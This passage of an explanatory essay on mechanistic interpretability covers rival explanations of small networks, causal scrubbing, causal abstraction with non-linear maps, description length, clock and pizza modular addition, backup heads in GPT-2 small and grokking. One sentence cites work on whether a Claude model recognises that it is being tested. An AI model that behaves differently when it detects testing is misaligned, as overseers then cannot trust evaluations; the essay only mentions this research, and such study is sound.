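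We can test Alice's account by taking her value h₁ − h₃ from the run on (1, 0), where it is 1, and putting it into the run on (0, 1), where it is 0. Her other value is already 1, so she predicts an output of 1. The network's total becomes 2, and its output is 1, as she predicted. We can test Bob's account by putting his "not both" value from the run on (1, 1) into the run on (0, 0). Both his values are then 0, so he predicts an output of 0, and the network does output 0. Each value can be tested on sixteen combinations of inputs, and Alice and Bob predict the output correctly for all of them. Their predictions are also correct when we replace both of their values at once.

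Length is not much help in choosing between Alice's and Bob's descriptions, because it depends on which logic gates the language has. Bob needs three gates (NAND, OR and AND). Alice needs five if she has to use NOT, AND and OR, but only three if the language has a gate for "this but not that".

A hypothesis about a network also predicts that certain activations can be replaced with activations from other inputs without changing the network's behaviour. Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* tests this prediction by making those replacements at random and checking whether the behaviour stays the same. Redwood applied the method to how a small language model continues repeated text and to a model that classifies strings of parentheses as balanced or unbalanced.

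Suppose a third student says the XOR network ignores h₃ and computes OR, which is correct for three of the four inputs. If so, replacing h₃ with its value from any other input would not change the output. But putting h₃ from (1, 1) into the run on (1, 0) lowers the total from 1 to −1 and changes the output from 1 to 0. Scrubbing refutes this student's hypothesis but not Alice's or Bob's. Vague hypotheses pass easily because they allow few replacements. For example, someone who claims only that the output depends on the whole hidden layer allows hardly any, so scrubbing has little chance of refuting the claim.

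### Counting the explanations that pass

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) studied how common such ties are. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three units to compute XOR, then searched it exhaustively for explanations that met the field's usual criteria.

Méloux and colleagues searched the network for circuits that still give every answer correctly when the rest of the network is deleted, and found 85. For each circuit, they then listed the ways of labelling its units as logic gates that fitted the units' activations. They found about 536 per circuit on average, or 45,543 in total. In a separate search, they started with algorithms and looked for groups of units that matched the algorithms' intermediate values under interchange interventions. They tried only two algorithms on this network and found 159 perfect matches, including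 some for each algorithm.

When the width of the hidden layers increased from two units to five, the median number of labelled circuits rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of matched algorithms and locations rose from 8 to 3,700. Fewer than 2 per cent of the networks had exactly one such match, and none had exactly one labelled circuit. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, but going beyond four gates did not reduce it significantly further. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten 0s from 1s, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

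The figure of 45,543 overstates the problem, because the labels only had to fit activations from ordinary runs. Méloux and colleagues list 24 labellings of one circuit in a similar network, whose output unit is fed by two units, A and B. The output unit computes "not A" in one labelling and "B but not A" in another. These differ only when A and B are both 0, which never happens on any input. A researcher could set both units to 0 and see whether the output is 1, as "not A" predicts, or 0.

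The 159 matches are harder to dismiss because they had already passed intervention tests. But those tests changed only one of the algorithm's variables at a time, and *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems* (2026) points out that changing several together can reveal interactions that single changes miss. Some of the 159 might fail such a test.

Méloux and colleagues conclude that the current criteria do not guarantee a unique explanation, and they leave open whether researchers need one. For those who do, they suggest stricter versions of causal abstraction, in which an explanation must account for all of the network's internal states and give a causal justification for whatever it leaves out. They accept that large language models may behave differently from toy networks, but they think anyone who expects the problem to disappear in larger models should show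 why.

*Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) provides some evidence from larger models. It took groups of neurons of the kind researchers report as explanations of a language model's answer and tested every subset of each group. Alternative explanations were common when the model was unsure of its answer and less common when it was confident. This is mildly encouraging, although testing subsets of one group can't reveal alternatives elsewhere in the model.

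### Maps that do the work themselves

A distributed intervention needs a map from the network's activations to the algorithm's variables. In practice, researchers often train the map by gradient descent to make the interchange interventions come out right, a method called distributed alignment search. They usually allow only rotations, but nothing in the definition of causal abstraction requires this. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, asked what would happen if the map could be any reversible function. They proved that any algorithm for a task then matches any network, under five assumptions:

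- The possible inputs are countable, as texts and digital images are.
- No two inputs give the same activations in any layer.
- Every layer can lead to every output, given suitable activations.
- The network has enough units, in a suitable order, to match the algorithm's steps.
- The network solves the task.

Because each input has its own activations, an unrestricted map can identify the input and look up what the algorithm would compute from it. After a swap, the map can look up the output the algorithm requires and choose activations that produce it. The network only has to keep its inputs distinct and be able to produce every output. Sutter and colleagues describe this as an extreme form of overfitting.

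The theorem shows only that a suitable map exists, so Sutter and colleagues also tried to train one. They used a three-layer network and the pair-comparison task that Geiger and colleagues discuss. When the map was a rotation, algorithms that begin by comparing the objects in a pair matched the early layers much better than the last one. With a flexible non-linear map, the same algorithms matched every layer almost perfectly. Even on an untrained network, the most complex map reached more than 80 per cent accuracy for the algorithm that compares both pairs. Another algorithm, which copies the first object and compares everything later, stayed near 50 per cent with every type of map. Sutter and colleagues attribute this to the map still not being flexible enough.

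They then tested Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters. The models read sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to" and should continue with "Juana". The algorithm determines whether the names appear in the order ABAB or ABBA and chooses the name accordingly. Only the two larger models learned the task. Yet a non-linear map could match the algorithm to models of every size, and the match was perfect when the models' weights were still random. The largest model began to learn the task at about step 3,000 of training, but an eight-layer map gave nearly perfect accuracy from the start.

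These scores came from swaps that were not in the map's training data, so an ordinary held-out test did not expose the problem. When Sutter and colleagues tested the map on names that did not appear in its training data, accuracy was low. A map that had captured the order of the names should have worked for new ones.

### Charging for the map

MDL can also count the bits needed to specify the map, which makes the total length

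L(algorithm) + L(map) + L(errors),

where the last term lists the swaps that the algorithm gets wrong.

Counting the map's length penalises maps that memorise, but only if researchers test them on enough different inputs. Suppose a variable is either 0 or 1. A map that looks up its value for each input takes one bit per input, or 1,000 bits for 1,000 inputs and 100,000 bits for 100,000. A map that reads the variable from a single direction among 1,024 activations takes about 8,200 bits at 8 bits per number, however many inputs there are. The memorising map is therefore shorter with 1,000 inputs but about twelve times as long with 100,000.

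It would probably also have raised suspicions about the untrained language models, which needed a deep non-linear map for a near-perfect match. In the fully trained 410-million-parameter model, a rotation came close. Accuracy with rotations also followed the model's own performance during training. Sutter and colleagues say this inclines them to believe the variable is encoded linearly, but that they cannot formally justify the inference. Rotations sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy, so even a linear map may do some of the task itself.

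Researchers still have to choose a code for maps. If rotations have short codes, variables that lie along straight lines will look like the real ones, and a network that stores a variable along a curve will seem to lack it. A code with short descriptions for curves would favour different variables. Sutter and colleagues compare this problem to the earlier debate about how complex a probe should be, which they consider unresolved. Voita and Titov had proposed measuring description length in that debate. *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems* likewise leaves the question of which valid abstractions are good explanations to future work.

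A more serious problem is that a false map can be just as short as a true one. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical language model that correctly makes verbs agree with their subjects in number. An added neuron records the subject's gender but has no outgoing connections, so it cannot affect anything. Suppose the neuron is −3 for "the man" and 3 for "the woman", and the direction that controls the verb is −1 for singular and 1 for plural. A distributed intervention could use the coordinate halfway between the neuron and the verb direction. The runs on "the man" and "the woman" differ by a total of 6 along this coordinate. Replacing its value in the run on "the man" with its value from "the woman" therefore raises the neuron by 3, from −3 to 0, and the verb direction by 3, from −1 to 2. The model now continues "The man next to the counter" with "are",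 as if the subject's gender controlled the number of the verb.

The coordinate that produces this illusion takes no more bits to describe than a genuine one. The problem can also arise without an artificial neuron, because models often contain information they don't use for the task. In experiments on subject–verb agreement and two-digit addition, distributed alignment search with linear maps only slightly more flexible than rotations found false features of this type. Including the map in the description length rules out disguised lookup tables, but it can't replace further experiments.

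### Clocks and pizzas

Modular addition is the best-known function for which researchers have proposed different algorithms. It adds two numbers and keeps the remainder after dividing by a fixed number, as on a clock, where 8 + 6 gives 2. Networks that learn it usually arrange the numbers in a circle. *Beyond Neural Collapse* (2026) lists seven studies that found this structure.

In the "clock" algorithm, the network adds angles. On a circle of twelve numbers, 8 is at 240° and 6 is at 180°. Their sum is 420°, which is the same as 60°, the position of 2. The network can do this by multiplying coordinates, because

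cos(α + β) = cos α cos β − sin α sin β,

and a similar formula gives the sine.

*The Clock and the Pizza* (2023) reported that many networks instead use a "pizza" algorithm, which averages the two points rather than multiplying their coordinates. The midpoint between 8 and 6 lies in the direction of 210°, and doubling that angle gives 420°, so the answer is again 2. The midpoint of two numbers on opposite sides of the circle is the centre, which has no direction, so the method fails for 8 and 2. With an odd number of points, no two are exactly opposite, but some pairs still give a weak signal. With 59 numbers, the midpoint of two that are 29 places apart is only 0.03 of a radius from the centre. If the network also has a circle on which the numbers go round twice, the same pair gives a strong signal there, because its midpoint is 0.999 of a radius from the centre.

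Small changes in a network's width or attention strength could switch it abruptly from one algorithm to the other. Many networks also ran several imperfect copies of the pizza algorithm in parallel. This was discouraging for someone hoping to infer the mechanism from the task, because the two algorithms give the same answers, both use circles, and neither is obviously shorter.

*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) later disputed that the clock and pizza algorithms are different, describing both as approximate versions of the Chinese remainder theorem. The exact theorem implies, for example, that the remainders after dividing by 3 and by 4 are enough to identify any number from 0 to 11. If the remainders are 2 and 3, the number is 11. In one pizza network, a group of neurons responded to roughly every fourth number, so its activity approximately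 gave the remainder after dividing by 4. Several groups with different spacings together identified the answer. A clock network showed the same pattern.

In *On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025), Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues studied together all the neurons that contribute to a representation, and compared hundreds of circuits. They concluded that the architectures associated with clocks and pizzas implement the same algorithm through geometrically equivalent representations.

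Description length gives some support to unification, because stating one algorithm for hundreds of networks takes fewer bits than describing each separately. But a shared description can be correct at one level and omit real differences at another. For example, "combine approximate remainders" does not specify whether a network's signal weakens for numbers on opposite sides of a circle. If only some networks have this weakness, distinguishing clocks from pizzas still helps predict their errors. If all the networks respond in the same way, the two names probably describe one mechanism.

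### Choosing among descriptions that pass

Gauderis and colleagues defend the simplest policy, which is to set a minimum standard of faithfulness and then choose the least complex explanation that meets it. MDL normally adds complexity and errors together, because a statistician with noisy data can't be sure which errors matter. They argue that someone with a network knows exactly what it computes, and can therefore insist on accuracy before considering length.

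Méloux and colleagues object that it would be strange to reject an entirely different explanation because it has one more node than its rival. Brevity may not even favour one explanation, as an example in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) shows. A network copies its input to two units, A and B, and outputs 1 if either is 1. A circuit with only A reproduces the network's behaviour, as does an equally short circuit with only B, but both are wrong. If the input is 1 and someone sets A to 0, the circuit with only A predicts an output of 0, but B keeps the output at 1. Only the longer description, with both units, predicts the results of every change to a single unit. Gauderis and colleagues can reasonably reply that their standard of faithfulness may include interventions, but then the interventions eliminate the false descriptions and brevity only ranks those that remain.

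*Evaluating Explanations*, by Ayonrinde and Jaburi, treats simplicity as one explanatory virtue among several. It draws on four accounts of how scientists should choose between theories: Bayesian, Kuhnian, Deutschian (after the physicist David Deutsch) and nomological, which emphasises general laws. It assesses clustering, sparse autoencoders, causal circuit analysis and compact proofs, and finds that interpretability methods often neglect simplicity, unification (bringing different phenomena under one account), co-explanation (accounting for several observations together) and nomological principles.

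This is closer to how scientists argue, and it explains why a common account of clocks and pizzas is attractive even to people who don't care about counting bits. But virtues can conflict. The remainder theorem unifies more networks, while the pizza algorithm makes more precise predictions about one of them. Unless researchers agree on how to weight the virtues, two of them can accept the same list and choose different explanations, and either could adjust the weights after seeing the results.

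Another option is to accept several explanations. *Paper Spotlight* concludes from the XOR example that the true mechanism is subjective and depends on which features a person finds useful. Méloux and colleagues mention a precedent in physics, where the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of mechanics assume different underlying entities but give identical predictions. By contrast, *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* holds that every network has a unique "ur-explanation" in terms of its learned internal structures, which other explanations match more or less closely. Its test compares intermediate activations layer by layer, but it can't distinguish Alice from Bob, because both calculate their values exactly from the same three activations.

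Accepting several explanations is reasonable when they predict the same result for every possible experiment, as the two formulations of mechanics do, but much less reasonable when they have only passed the same few tests. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) varied seven defensible choices in circuit analysis and obtained different circuits. These circuits were not functionally interchangeable, so accepting all of them would mean accepting conflicting claims about what the parts do.

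The remaining policy is to judge explanations by their usefulness. In December 2025, Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* announced that the company's mechanistic interpretability team had moved away from ambitious reverse-engineering. The team now looks for problems that bear directly on the safety of advanced AI, and measures progress on proxy tasks, which are measurable stand-ins for the real goal. The team recommends trying the simplest methods first, such as prompting or probing, and designing new ones only when those fail. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) cited Anthropic's work on whether a Claude model recognises that it is being tested, where adding a direction to the activations had worked better than more complex methods.

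This is sensible for someone with a specific job to do. If Alice's and Bob's explanations support the same edits, they have no practical reason to choose between them. But a proxy task covers only certain conditions, and a false description can do well in those and fail in others. The non-linear map for the Pythia models, for example, would have passed a proxy task that used familiar names. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* criticises measuring success by a chosen downstream metric. A commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* raised a different objection, that nobody can predict how the most important breakthroughs will be useful. Newton and Darwin could hardly have justified their work by its expected applications. This is a fair point about funding research, but it doesn't help anyone decide which of two explanations to believe.

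### Experiments that break ties

The best way to break a tie is to find an experiment for which the candidates predict different results. Researchers should fix the algorithm and the map before running the experiment, since a flexible map can be retrained to fit almost any result.

To test for the clock and the pizza, one could stretch one number's vector before the network combines it with the other. Suppose someone doubles the length of the vector for 8 and asks for 8 + 6. An ideal clock multiplies coordinates, so its result doubles in length but still points to 2. In an ideal pizza, the midpoint moves towards 8, to about 221°. The pizza then doubles that angle, which gives about 82°, closest to 3. A network that runs several imperfect copies might do something in between. But if the networks called clocks and those called pizzas all responded alike, that would be good evidence for a single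 algorithm.

Researchers can expose some false matches just by running the network on new inputs. In the example of gender and verbs, the intervention made gender appear to control number, but changing "the man" to "the woman" in the text does not alter the direction that controls the verb. This test shows whether a supposed cause has its effect in ordinary runs, as well as after a swap. It is especially useful when a false algorithm happens to give the right outputs, because behaviour alone would not reveal the mistake. For the algorithm that tracks the order of names, the corresponding test uses names that were not used to train the map.

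Experiments of this kind can't distinguish Alice's account from Bob's, because the two predict the same output for every state of the hidden units that both cover. Each also covers some states that the other does not. If someone sets h₁ and h₂ to 1 and h₃ to 0, for example, both of Alice's values are 1 and she correctly predicts an output of 1. Bob's "at least one" is 2, which his account doesn't define. He could treat 2 as true, and Alice could make similar repairs, but they would then both be describing a unit that outputs 1 when h₁ + h₂ − 2h₃ is greater than 1/2. That description covers every state of the hidden units without using AND or OR for the output unit, so Alice and Bob would no longer disagree about which of them the network really computes.

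## Dealing with redundant parts

Alice's and Bob's explanations of the XOR network both use all three hidden units, but a short description can leave out part of a network. This is especially likely when the network has redundant parts, each of which could produce the same effect alone.

In the simplest case, as in the earlier network that copied its input to two units, parts A and B are each enough to produce the output. A researcher who removes each part separately, with the other in place, might conclude that neither matters. A researcher who deletes unnecessary parts one after another will be left with {A} or {B}, depending on which they try to delete first. Each is a shortest sufficient account of the output, but only the complete account, {A, B}, predicts that the network will still produce the output if either part is removed and will fail to if both are.

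Whether MDL keeps B depends on whether the description has to cover the network's behaviour or its weights. Suppose A and B are identical, with 1,000 weights each at 8 bits per weight. A description of the behaviour that includes only A takes 8,000 bits and makes no errors, so adding B would only make it longer. A description of the weights has to include B, but it doesn't have to list B's weights separately. The instruction "another copy of A" and a location might take 20 bits, for a total of 8,020 instead of 16,000.

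Real copies are rarely exact. If B has the same 64 units as A in a different order, specifying the order takes up to 296 bits, and listing small differences between the weights could take thousands more. The saving would shrink, but B would stay in the description. B would drop out again if the code for the weights allowed any error that left the outputs unchanged.

Redundancy also weakens one of the tests for a short rule. In a network that adds digits from two lists, erasing a(3) should make as many as ten answers wrong. But if the network has a spare copy of its lists and adding circuit, erasing a(3) in one copy may change no answers, and a researcher could wrongly conclude that the network doesn't add.

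### Backup heads in GPT-2 small

The best-known example of redundancy in a language model comes from *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022). The paper studies how GPT-2 small completes sentences in which one of two people gives something to the other, like the earlier one about Juana and Kristi. The right answer is the name that appears only once. Three of the model's 144 attention heads, called name movers, attend to this name and copy it to the output.

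To remove a head, they replaced its output with its average output over similar sentences containing three unrelated names. They measured performance by the difference between the two names' logits, the scores the model converts into probabilities. Removing all three name movers reduced this difference by only 5 per cent, because eight other heads compensated. Before the removal, four of these backup heads behaved much like name movers, two copied both names equally, and two mostly copied the wrong name.

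Wang and colleagues concluded that a circuit must do more than reproduce the model's behaviour, and they defined three criteria for one. Let F(C) be the average logit difference when only the heads in circuit C work normally, and let F(M) be the average logit difference for the whole model.

- **Faithfulness:** |F(M) − F(C)| is small.
- **Completeness:** for every set K of heads in C, the circuit and the model still perform similarly after losing K, so |F(C without K) − F(M without K)| is small.
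- **Minimality:** for every head v in C, there is some set K of other heads such that removing v makes a large difference once K has gone.

In the two-part example, {A} is faithful but not complete, because removing A leaves the circuit empty while the model still has B. The circuit {A, B} is complete. It is also minimal, because each part matters once the other is removed. A cruder minimality test that removed one part at a time would reject {A, B} and accept {A}.

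The 26-head circuit that Wang and colleagues proposed had a logit difference 0.46 below the model's 3.56. A smaller circuit, without the backup heads or two heads that lower the right name's logit, came within 0.1 of the model. It was therefore both shorter to describe and more faithful, but removing random sets of heads, or all the heads of one kind, showed that it was much less complete.

The larger circuit passed those tests but failed a harder one. Wang and colleagues searched for sets of heads whose removal would make the circuit and the model differ most. For some sets, the logit differences of the circuit and the model were up to 3.09 apart, which is 87 per cent of the model's original logit difference. These sets mixed heads of several kinds and were mostly impossible to interpret. The circuit was therefore still incomplete, even though Wang and colleagues had deliberately included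 redundant parts.

### Spare parts and counterweights

Wang and colleagues suspected that the backup heads resulted from dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network. But McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found similar behaviour in a 7-billion-parameter language model trained without dropout. They removed attention layers one at a time while the model completed 1,209 factual prompts. In some cases a later attention layer contributed more to the answer. Late feed-forward layers, which normally lower the score (logit) of the model's top-ranked token, also lowered it less. At middle layers, these changes together restored about 70 per cent of the lost score.

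This is called self-repair, but it doesn't always involve a spare part. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measured it for individual heads on ordinary text, in several families of models. If a head directly adds 0.5 to the right token's logit, and removing the head lowers that logit by only 0.2, self-repair is 0.3. They found that self-repair was usually partial and varied greatly from token to token, sometimes more than making up for the loss.

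Rushing and Nanda attribute possibly 30 per cent of self-repair to normalisation, a step in which the model divides its activations by their overall size. Removing a head often makes the activations smaller, so the model divides by a smaller number, which scales up the remaining contributions. Suppose the right token's logit is 15 and the removed head contributed 0.5 of that. If normalisation then scales up the rest by 2 per cent, the new logit is 14.5 × 1.02 = 14.79, a fall of 0.21 rather than 0.5. Rescaling has made up more than half the loss without any other part taking over the head's job.

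Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that much of what looks like repair comes from parts that were already counteracting the removed part before its removal. Suppose one neuron adds 5 to the right answer's score and a later neuron responds by subtracting 2. Removing the first neuron lowers the score by only 3 because the later neuron stops subtracting, but a researcher who expected a fall of 5 would attribute the difference to repair.

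Ahmad and colleagues gradually weakened the important neurons to tell the two possibilities apart. A spare part should stay the same until the signal is weak enough to switch it on, while a counterweight should change in proportion to the signal. They used a true-or-false task and four models from different families, with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Of the 81 later directions they tested, 52 behaved as counterweights and 16 reinforced the signal. Straight lines fitted at three signal strengths predicted the responses at two others fairly well, with an R² of 0.65 to 0.91 depending on the model.

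This is good evidence for gradual responses, but it comes mainly from one task, and other smooth curves might fit as well as straight lines. Ahmad and colleagues also chose directions that write words related to truth or falsity, so the proportion of counterweights may differ elsewhere.

A short description can leave out parts that counteract others, just as it can leave out backup parts. If one neuron adds 3 to a score and a second subtracts 2, "the first neuron adds 3" is shorter than a description of both and correctly predicts the effect of removing the first. But it wrongly implies that removing the second has no effect, when doing so would raise the score by 2.

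The backup heads in GPT-2 small seem to be more than counterweights in this narrow sense. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, removed the name movers again, using their own prompts. The logit difference fell from 2.57 to 2.29, while the backup heads' direct contribution rose from 0.57 to 1.68. When they also held the backup heads at their original outputs, performance fell by a further 0.57, so the backups' response had contributed part of the answer.

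Ahmad and colleagues found that seven of the ten heads they could test in this circuit responded linearly, and they classify all seven as counterweights. These results are compatible because they define a counterweight as anything whose contribution rises as the original signal falls, so a head can qualify even if it supports the right name throughout. Such a head can still help produce the answer when the name movers are gone, even though it doesn't suddenly switch on.

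A model can also compensate in both ways at once. Retrieval heads fetch information from earlier text. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) reports that when ten of them were removed one after another from Pythia-410M, a small language model, the backup heads responded more strongly and other heads almost stopped suppressing copied tokens.

### One mechanism or two

Parts can overlap without being copies. Bushnaq and colleagues found an example in the attention layers of the language model they decomposed with VPD. An attention head compares a query from the current word with keys from earlier words to determine where to attend. One query subcomponent responds to certain verbs, such as "is", and interacts strongly with two key subcomponents. One of these responds to "it", and the other responds most strongly to "there" but also to "here" and "it".

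When the model processes "it is", both key subcomponents direct attention back to "it". Only the second responds to "there is", and only the first responds to "it" in "make it probable". They also pass on similar information. The same four value subcomponents, which determine what attention carries forward, are the most likely to matter alongside either key subcomponent, but another tends to matter only alongside the second.

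Whether these are two mechanisms or one depends partly on how finely we describe them. We can fairly describe the pair as a detector of phrases like "it is" and "there is". But the longer description, with two detectors, lets us predict that removing the first would affect "make it probable" much more than "there is", which is a good reason to count two if we want to edit the model. Bushnaq and colleagues leave the detectors' effects on later layers to future work.

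VPD tends to mark both key subcomponents as important on "it is", which further suggests that neither can fully replace the other. VPD is designed to mark as few subcomponents as possible as important. If A and B were perfect substitutes, it could mark A as important and B as unimportant on every input. Removing B along with any other unimportant subcomponents would then do no harm, because A would always remain.

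By the same reasoning, VPD can leave a spare part out of its explanations of every input, the kind of omission Vigouroux and Sharkey warned about. Even a demanding ablation test can miss a redundant part if it never removes the other part that does the same job.

The test does catch many other omissions. After "The princess lost", the model gives "her" a probability of 0.586. Bushnaq and colleagues looked for the fewest subcomponents that could produce this prediction by themselves and found six. Some encode that a princess is female, and others predict a pronoun after "lost". When they required the prediction to hold under damaging ablations of the remaining subcomponents, they needed 150 subcomponents, and the worst ablations still lowered the probability to 0.443.

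The six parts are nearly the same as the strongest parts of the larger set, so the parts in the short account do contribute. However, when only those six remain, the model gives "her" a probability of 0.895, much higher than normal. The short account must therefore omit parts that together make "her" less likely.

### Knowledge in repeated pieces

*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (2025) suggests that repetition is common for a more general reason. According to its fractured entangled representation hypothesis, ordinary training tends to split information that belongs together into separate, partly redundant pieces. These pieces also become mixed up with unrelated functions, so changing one behaviour disturbs others.

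The main evidence comes from small networks that each generate a single image. Some came from Picbreeder, a website where people evolved images by repeatedly choosing the ones they liked. Others were trained by gradient descent to produce the same images. The two kinds of network had very different internal representations. In the evolved networks, changing one weight often altered a meaningful property of the image, while similar changes in the trained networks mostly distorted it.

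Fractured knowledge differs from a backup because the network may need every piece. Suppose a network that adds digits stores a(3) twice, using one copy when the second digit is 0 to 4 and the other when it is 5 to 9. Erasing one copy can make five answers wrong, but the 86-bit rule, which contains a(3) only once, predicts up to ten wrong answers. The rule describes the outputs perfectly but merges two parts that the network keeps separate. *Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II* (2025) argues theoretically that two representations can be equivalent on observed data and still respond differently to interventions. This argument clarifies what the hypothesis claims but does not test it.

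It is unclear how far the image results generalise, because a network that draws only one image has little need for reusable parts. The evolved networks also had a history of human choices that the trained ones lacked, so the training algorithm may not explain the whole difference. Evidence from larger networks is mixed. InceptionV1 uses the same edge detectors for many objects, but the two overlapping detectors of "it is" look like a mild case of fracture.

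### Searching for what is missing

To find redundant parts, researchers have to remove parts both one at a time and in groups, because single removals miss spare parts and group removals can miss parts whose effects cancel. Trying every group is rarely possible, because n parts have 2^n subsets. The 26 heads in the circuit of Wang and colleagues have about 67 million subsets, and all 144 heads in GPT-2 small have about 2 × 10^43. Testing only pairs of those 144 heads would take 10,296 removals but would miss any function with three interchangeable copies.

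Gong and colleagues propose a cheaper search for someone who already knows one group of important parts, S. They measure the effect of removing each other part u twice, once with S in place and once without it, and rank the parts by

growth(u) = effect of removing u after S − effect of removing u alone.

With 141 candidate heads, this takes 284 evaluations, including two with no candidate removed. The second measurement is essential because, as Gong and colleagues prove, a completely dormant backup can look identical to an irrelevant part in every measurement of the two parts in the intact model.

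When the name movers were removed from GPT-2 small, the search ranked a known backup head above a randomly chosen other head about 94 per cent of the time, compared with 67 per cent for the best method that used only the intact model. The figure was only 40 per cent when other groups of three heads that did similar damage were removed, so the search was responding to the loss of the name movers. The evidence from other cases is weaker. The ranking agreed with directly measured repair in eleven of twelve further tests, but the average agreement across all twelve was only 0.12, where 1 would be perfect. In each of eight other models, adding the highest-ranked heads to a circuit worked better than adding random heads, but it worked better than adding the next most obvious heads in only five.

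*Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) offers a method that doesn't need a known group. It combines two experiments. One puts activations from an altered sentence into a normal run, and the other puts normal activations into a run on the altered sentence. If parts A and B are substitutes, disrupting A in the normal run changes nothing, but restoring A in the altered run brings back the answer. The same is true of B, so the second experiment finds both parts. If the output needs A and B together, only the first experiment finds them. Both experiments find parts whose effects add up.

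In GPT-2 small, connections that this method identified as substitutes nearly always came from heads with the same function. The resulting circuits also varied less between random starting points than circuits from the first experiment alone. They were no more faithful, as we should expect if the usual method omits only redundant parts. Chen and colleagues have to assume that both experiments should select the same number of connections, and a different cut-off could change how they classify some connections.

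Their method can also miss more complicated arrangements. Suppose the output needs either A and C together or B and D together. Disrupting any one of the four parts changes nothing, and neither does restoring any one. Researchers would have to test at least some pairs to discover either route.

A report should list every sufficient set the search found and the groups of parts it tested. The list can be long, since a network with ten pairs of interchangeable parts can have 1,024 smallest sufficient sets, but "any one from each of these ten pairs" describes them all briefly. If the data include the results of removing groups of parts, MDL favours this description over a single sufficient set, because an account that omits one part of a pair will predict some of those results incorrectly.

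Researchers should then look for inputs to which the supposed copies respond differently. For the two detectors, these include "there is" and "make it probable". Wang and colleagues designed similar inputs to test their whole circuit, which relies on detecting that one name appears twice. When they added a sentence that also repeated the other name, the model rated the wrong answer more likely 23 per cent of the time, up from 0.7 per cent. When the added sentence repeated the original name instead, the figure was 0.4 per cent, so the extra sentence alone was not responsible. A natural way to test the backup heads would be to remove the name movers and use sentences on which heads that copy the right name should give different answers from heads that follow the subject.

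## Dealing with memorised cases and shortcuts

A redundant part of a network repeats something the description already contains, so including it adds only a few bits. A memorised case adds more because no rule covers it and the description has to list it separately. Networks memorise a lot, so a researcher whose short rule gets some cases wrong needs to know whether the network has memorised those cases or works in a different way from the rule.

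### Rules with exceptions

For the table of a hundred digits, the additive rule takes about 86 bits and the full table takes 332. Identifying an entry that breaks the rule takes log₂(100), or 6.64, bits, and giving its digit takes log₂(10), or 3.32, bits. Each exception therefore adds about 10 bits, and the rule with its list of exceptions is shorter than the table for up to 24 exceptions. A more efficient method would encode the number of exceptions, then their positions as a single set, then their digits, excluding the one the rule predicts for each. This raises the limit to 45 exceptions, nearly half the table.

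MDL allows for memorised cases, but it may lead us to infer a rule where the network stores a table. If a rule has five exceptions, the shortest description of the outputs is the rule plus a short list of those exceptions, at about 136 bits. This is still the shortest description of the outputs even if the network has a hundred units that each store one answer.

Even a network that adds can store an exception in more than one way. Suppose the rule gives 2 for the pair (3, 8), but the network's answer is 6. The network might store the 6 and ignore the sum, or store a correction of 4 and add it to the sum. Both take about 10 bits to describe. If someone changes a(3) from 7 to 8, a network that stores the answer will still give 6, but one that stores the correction will give 7.

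### Grokking

Some networks start by memorising and later learn the rule. Power and others reported this in small networks trained on modular arithmetic, and called it grokking. The networks soon got every training example right but did badly on new ones. After many more training steps, they suddenly began to get the new examples right too.

*Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (2023) proposes that a network contains two families of circuits that both do well on the training data, one that memorises and one that generalises. Weight decay, a training penalty on large weights, favours the circuit that needs smaller weights to produce equally confident answers. The generalising circuit is more efficient in this sense but takes longer to learn. The paper predicted that a network that has generalised would go back to memorising if it trained further on a much smaller dataset. Experiments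 confirmed this effect, called "ungrokking".

The size of the dataset matters because a list of answers grows with the number of cases and a rule doesn't, as *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023) points out. There are 12,769 sums modulo 113. Listing the answers to a fifth of them takes about 17,400 bits, whereas two lists of 113 numbers, like those in the ten-by-ten example, take about 1,500. In the simple networks studied in *Quantifying the Memorization-to-Generalization Transition* (2026), using 41 per cent more training data halved the time to grok, while doubling the network's width reduced it by only about a sixth. At that rate, halving the time through width alone would take a network about 13 times as wide.

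Small weights do not guarantee a short description, so DeMoss, Sapora and colleagues (2024) tried to measure description length more directly in *The Complexity Dynamics of Grokking*. They trained small transformers on addition, subtraction, multiplication and division modulo 113, and estimated each network's complexity at many points in training.

1. Simplify the weight matrices by reducing their rank and rounding the numbers.
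2. Reject the simplified network if its loss differs from the original's by more than a fixed amount.
3. Compress the remaining numbers with bzip2, an ordinary file-compression program, and search for the simplification that gives the smallest file.

In networks trained with weight decay or a stronger penalty, complexity rose while they memorised and fell as they generalised. Networks trained without any penalty stayed complex and never generalised. DeMoss and colleagues had to simplify the weights before compressing them. When they compressed the raw weights, the file size hardly changed during training, because most of the file was random detail left over from the starting weights and the training process.

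This is good evidence that generalising networks can have shorter descriptions than memorising ones, but the measure is fairly crude. In the main experiments, the loss could change by 1, enough for the typical probability of the right answer to fall from nearly 100 per cent to about 37, though DeMoss and colleagues found the same rise and fall with other tolerances. Their stronger penalty also directly rewards low rank, which their compression exploits, so some of the fall in those networks is unsurprising. A smaller file also doesn't show which algorithm replaced the stored answers.

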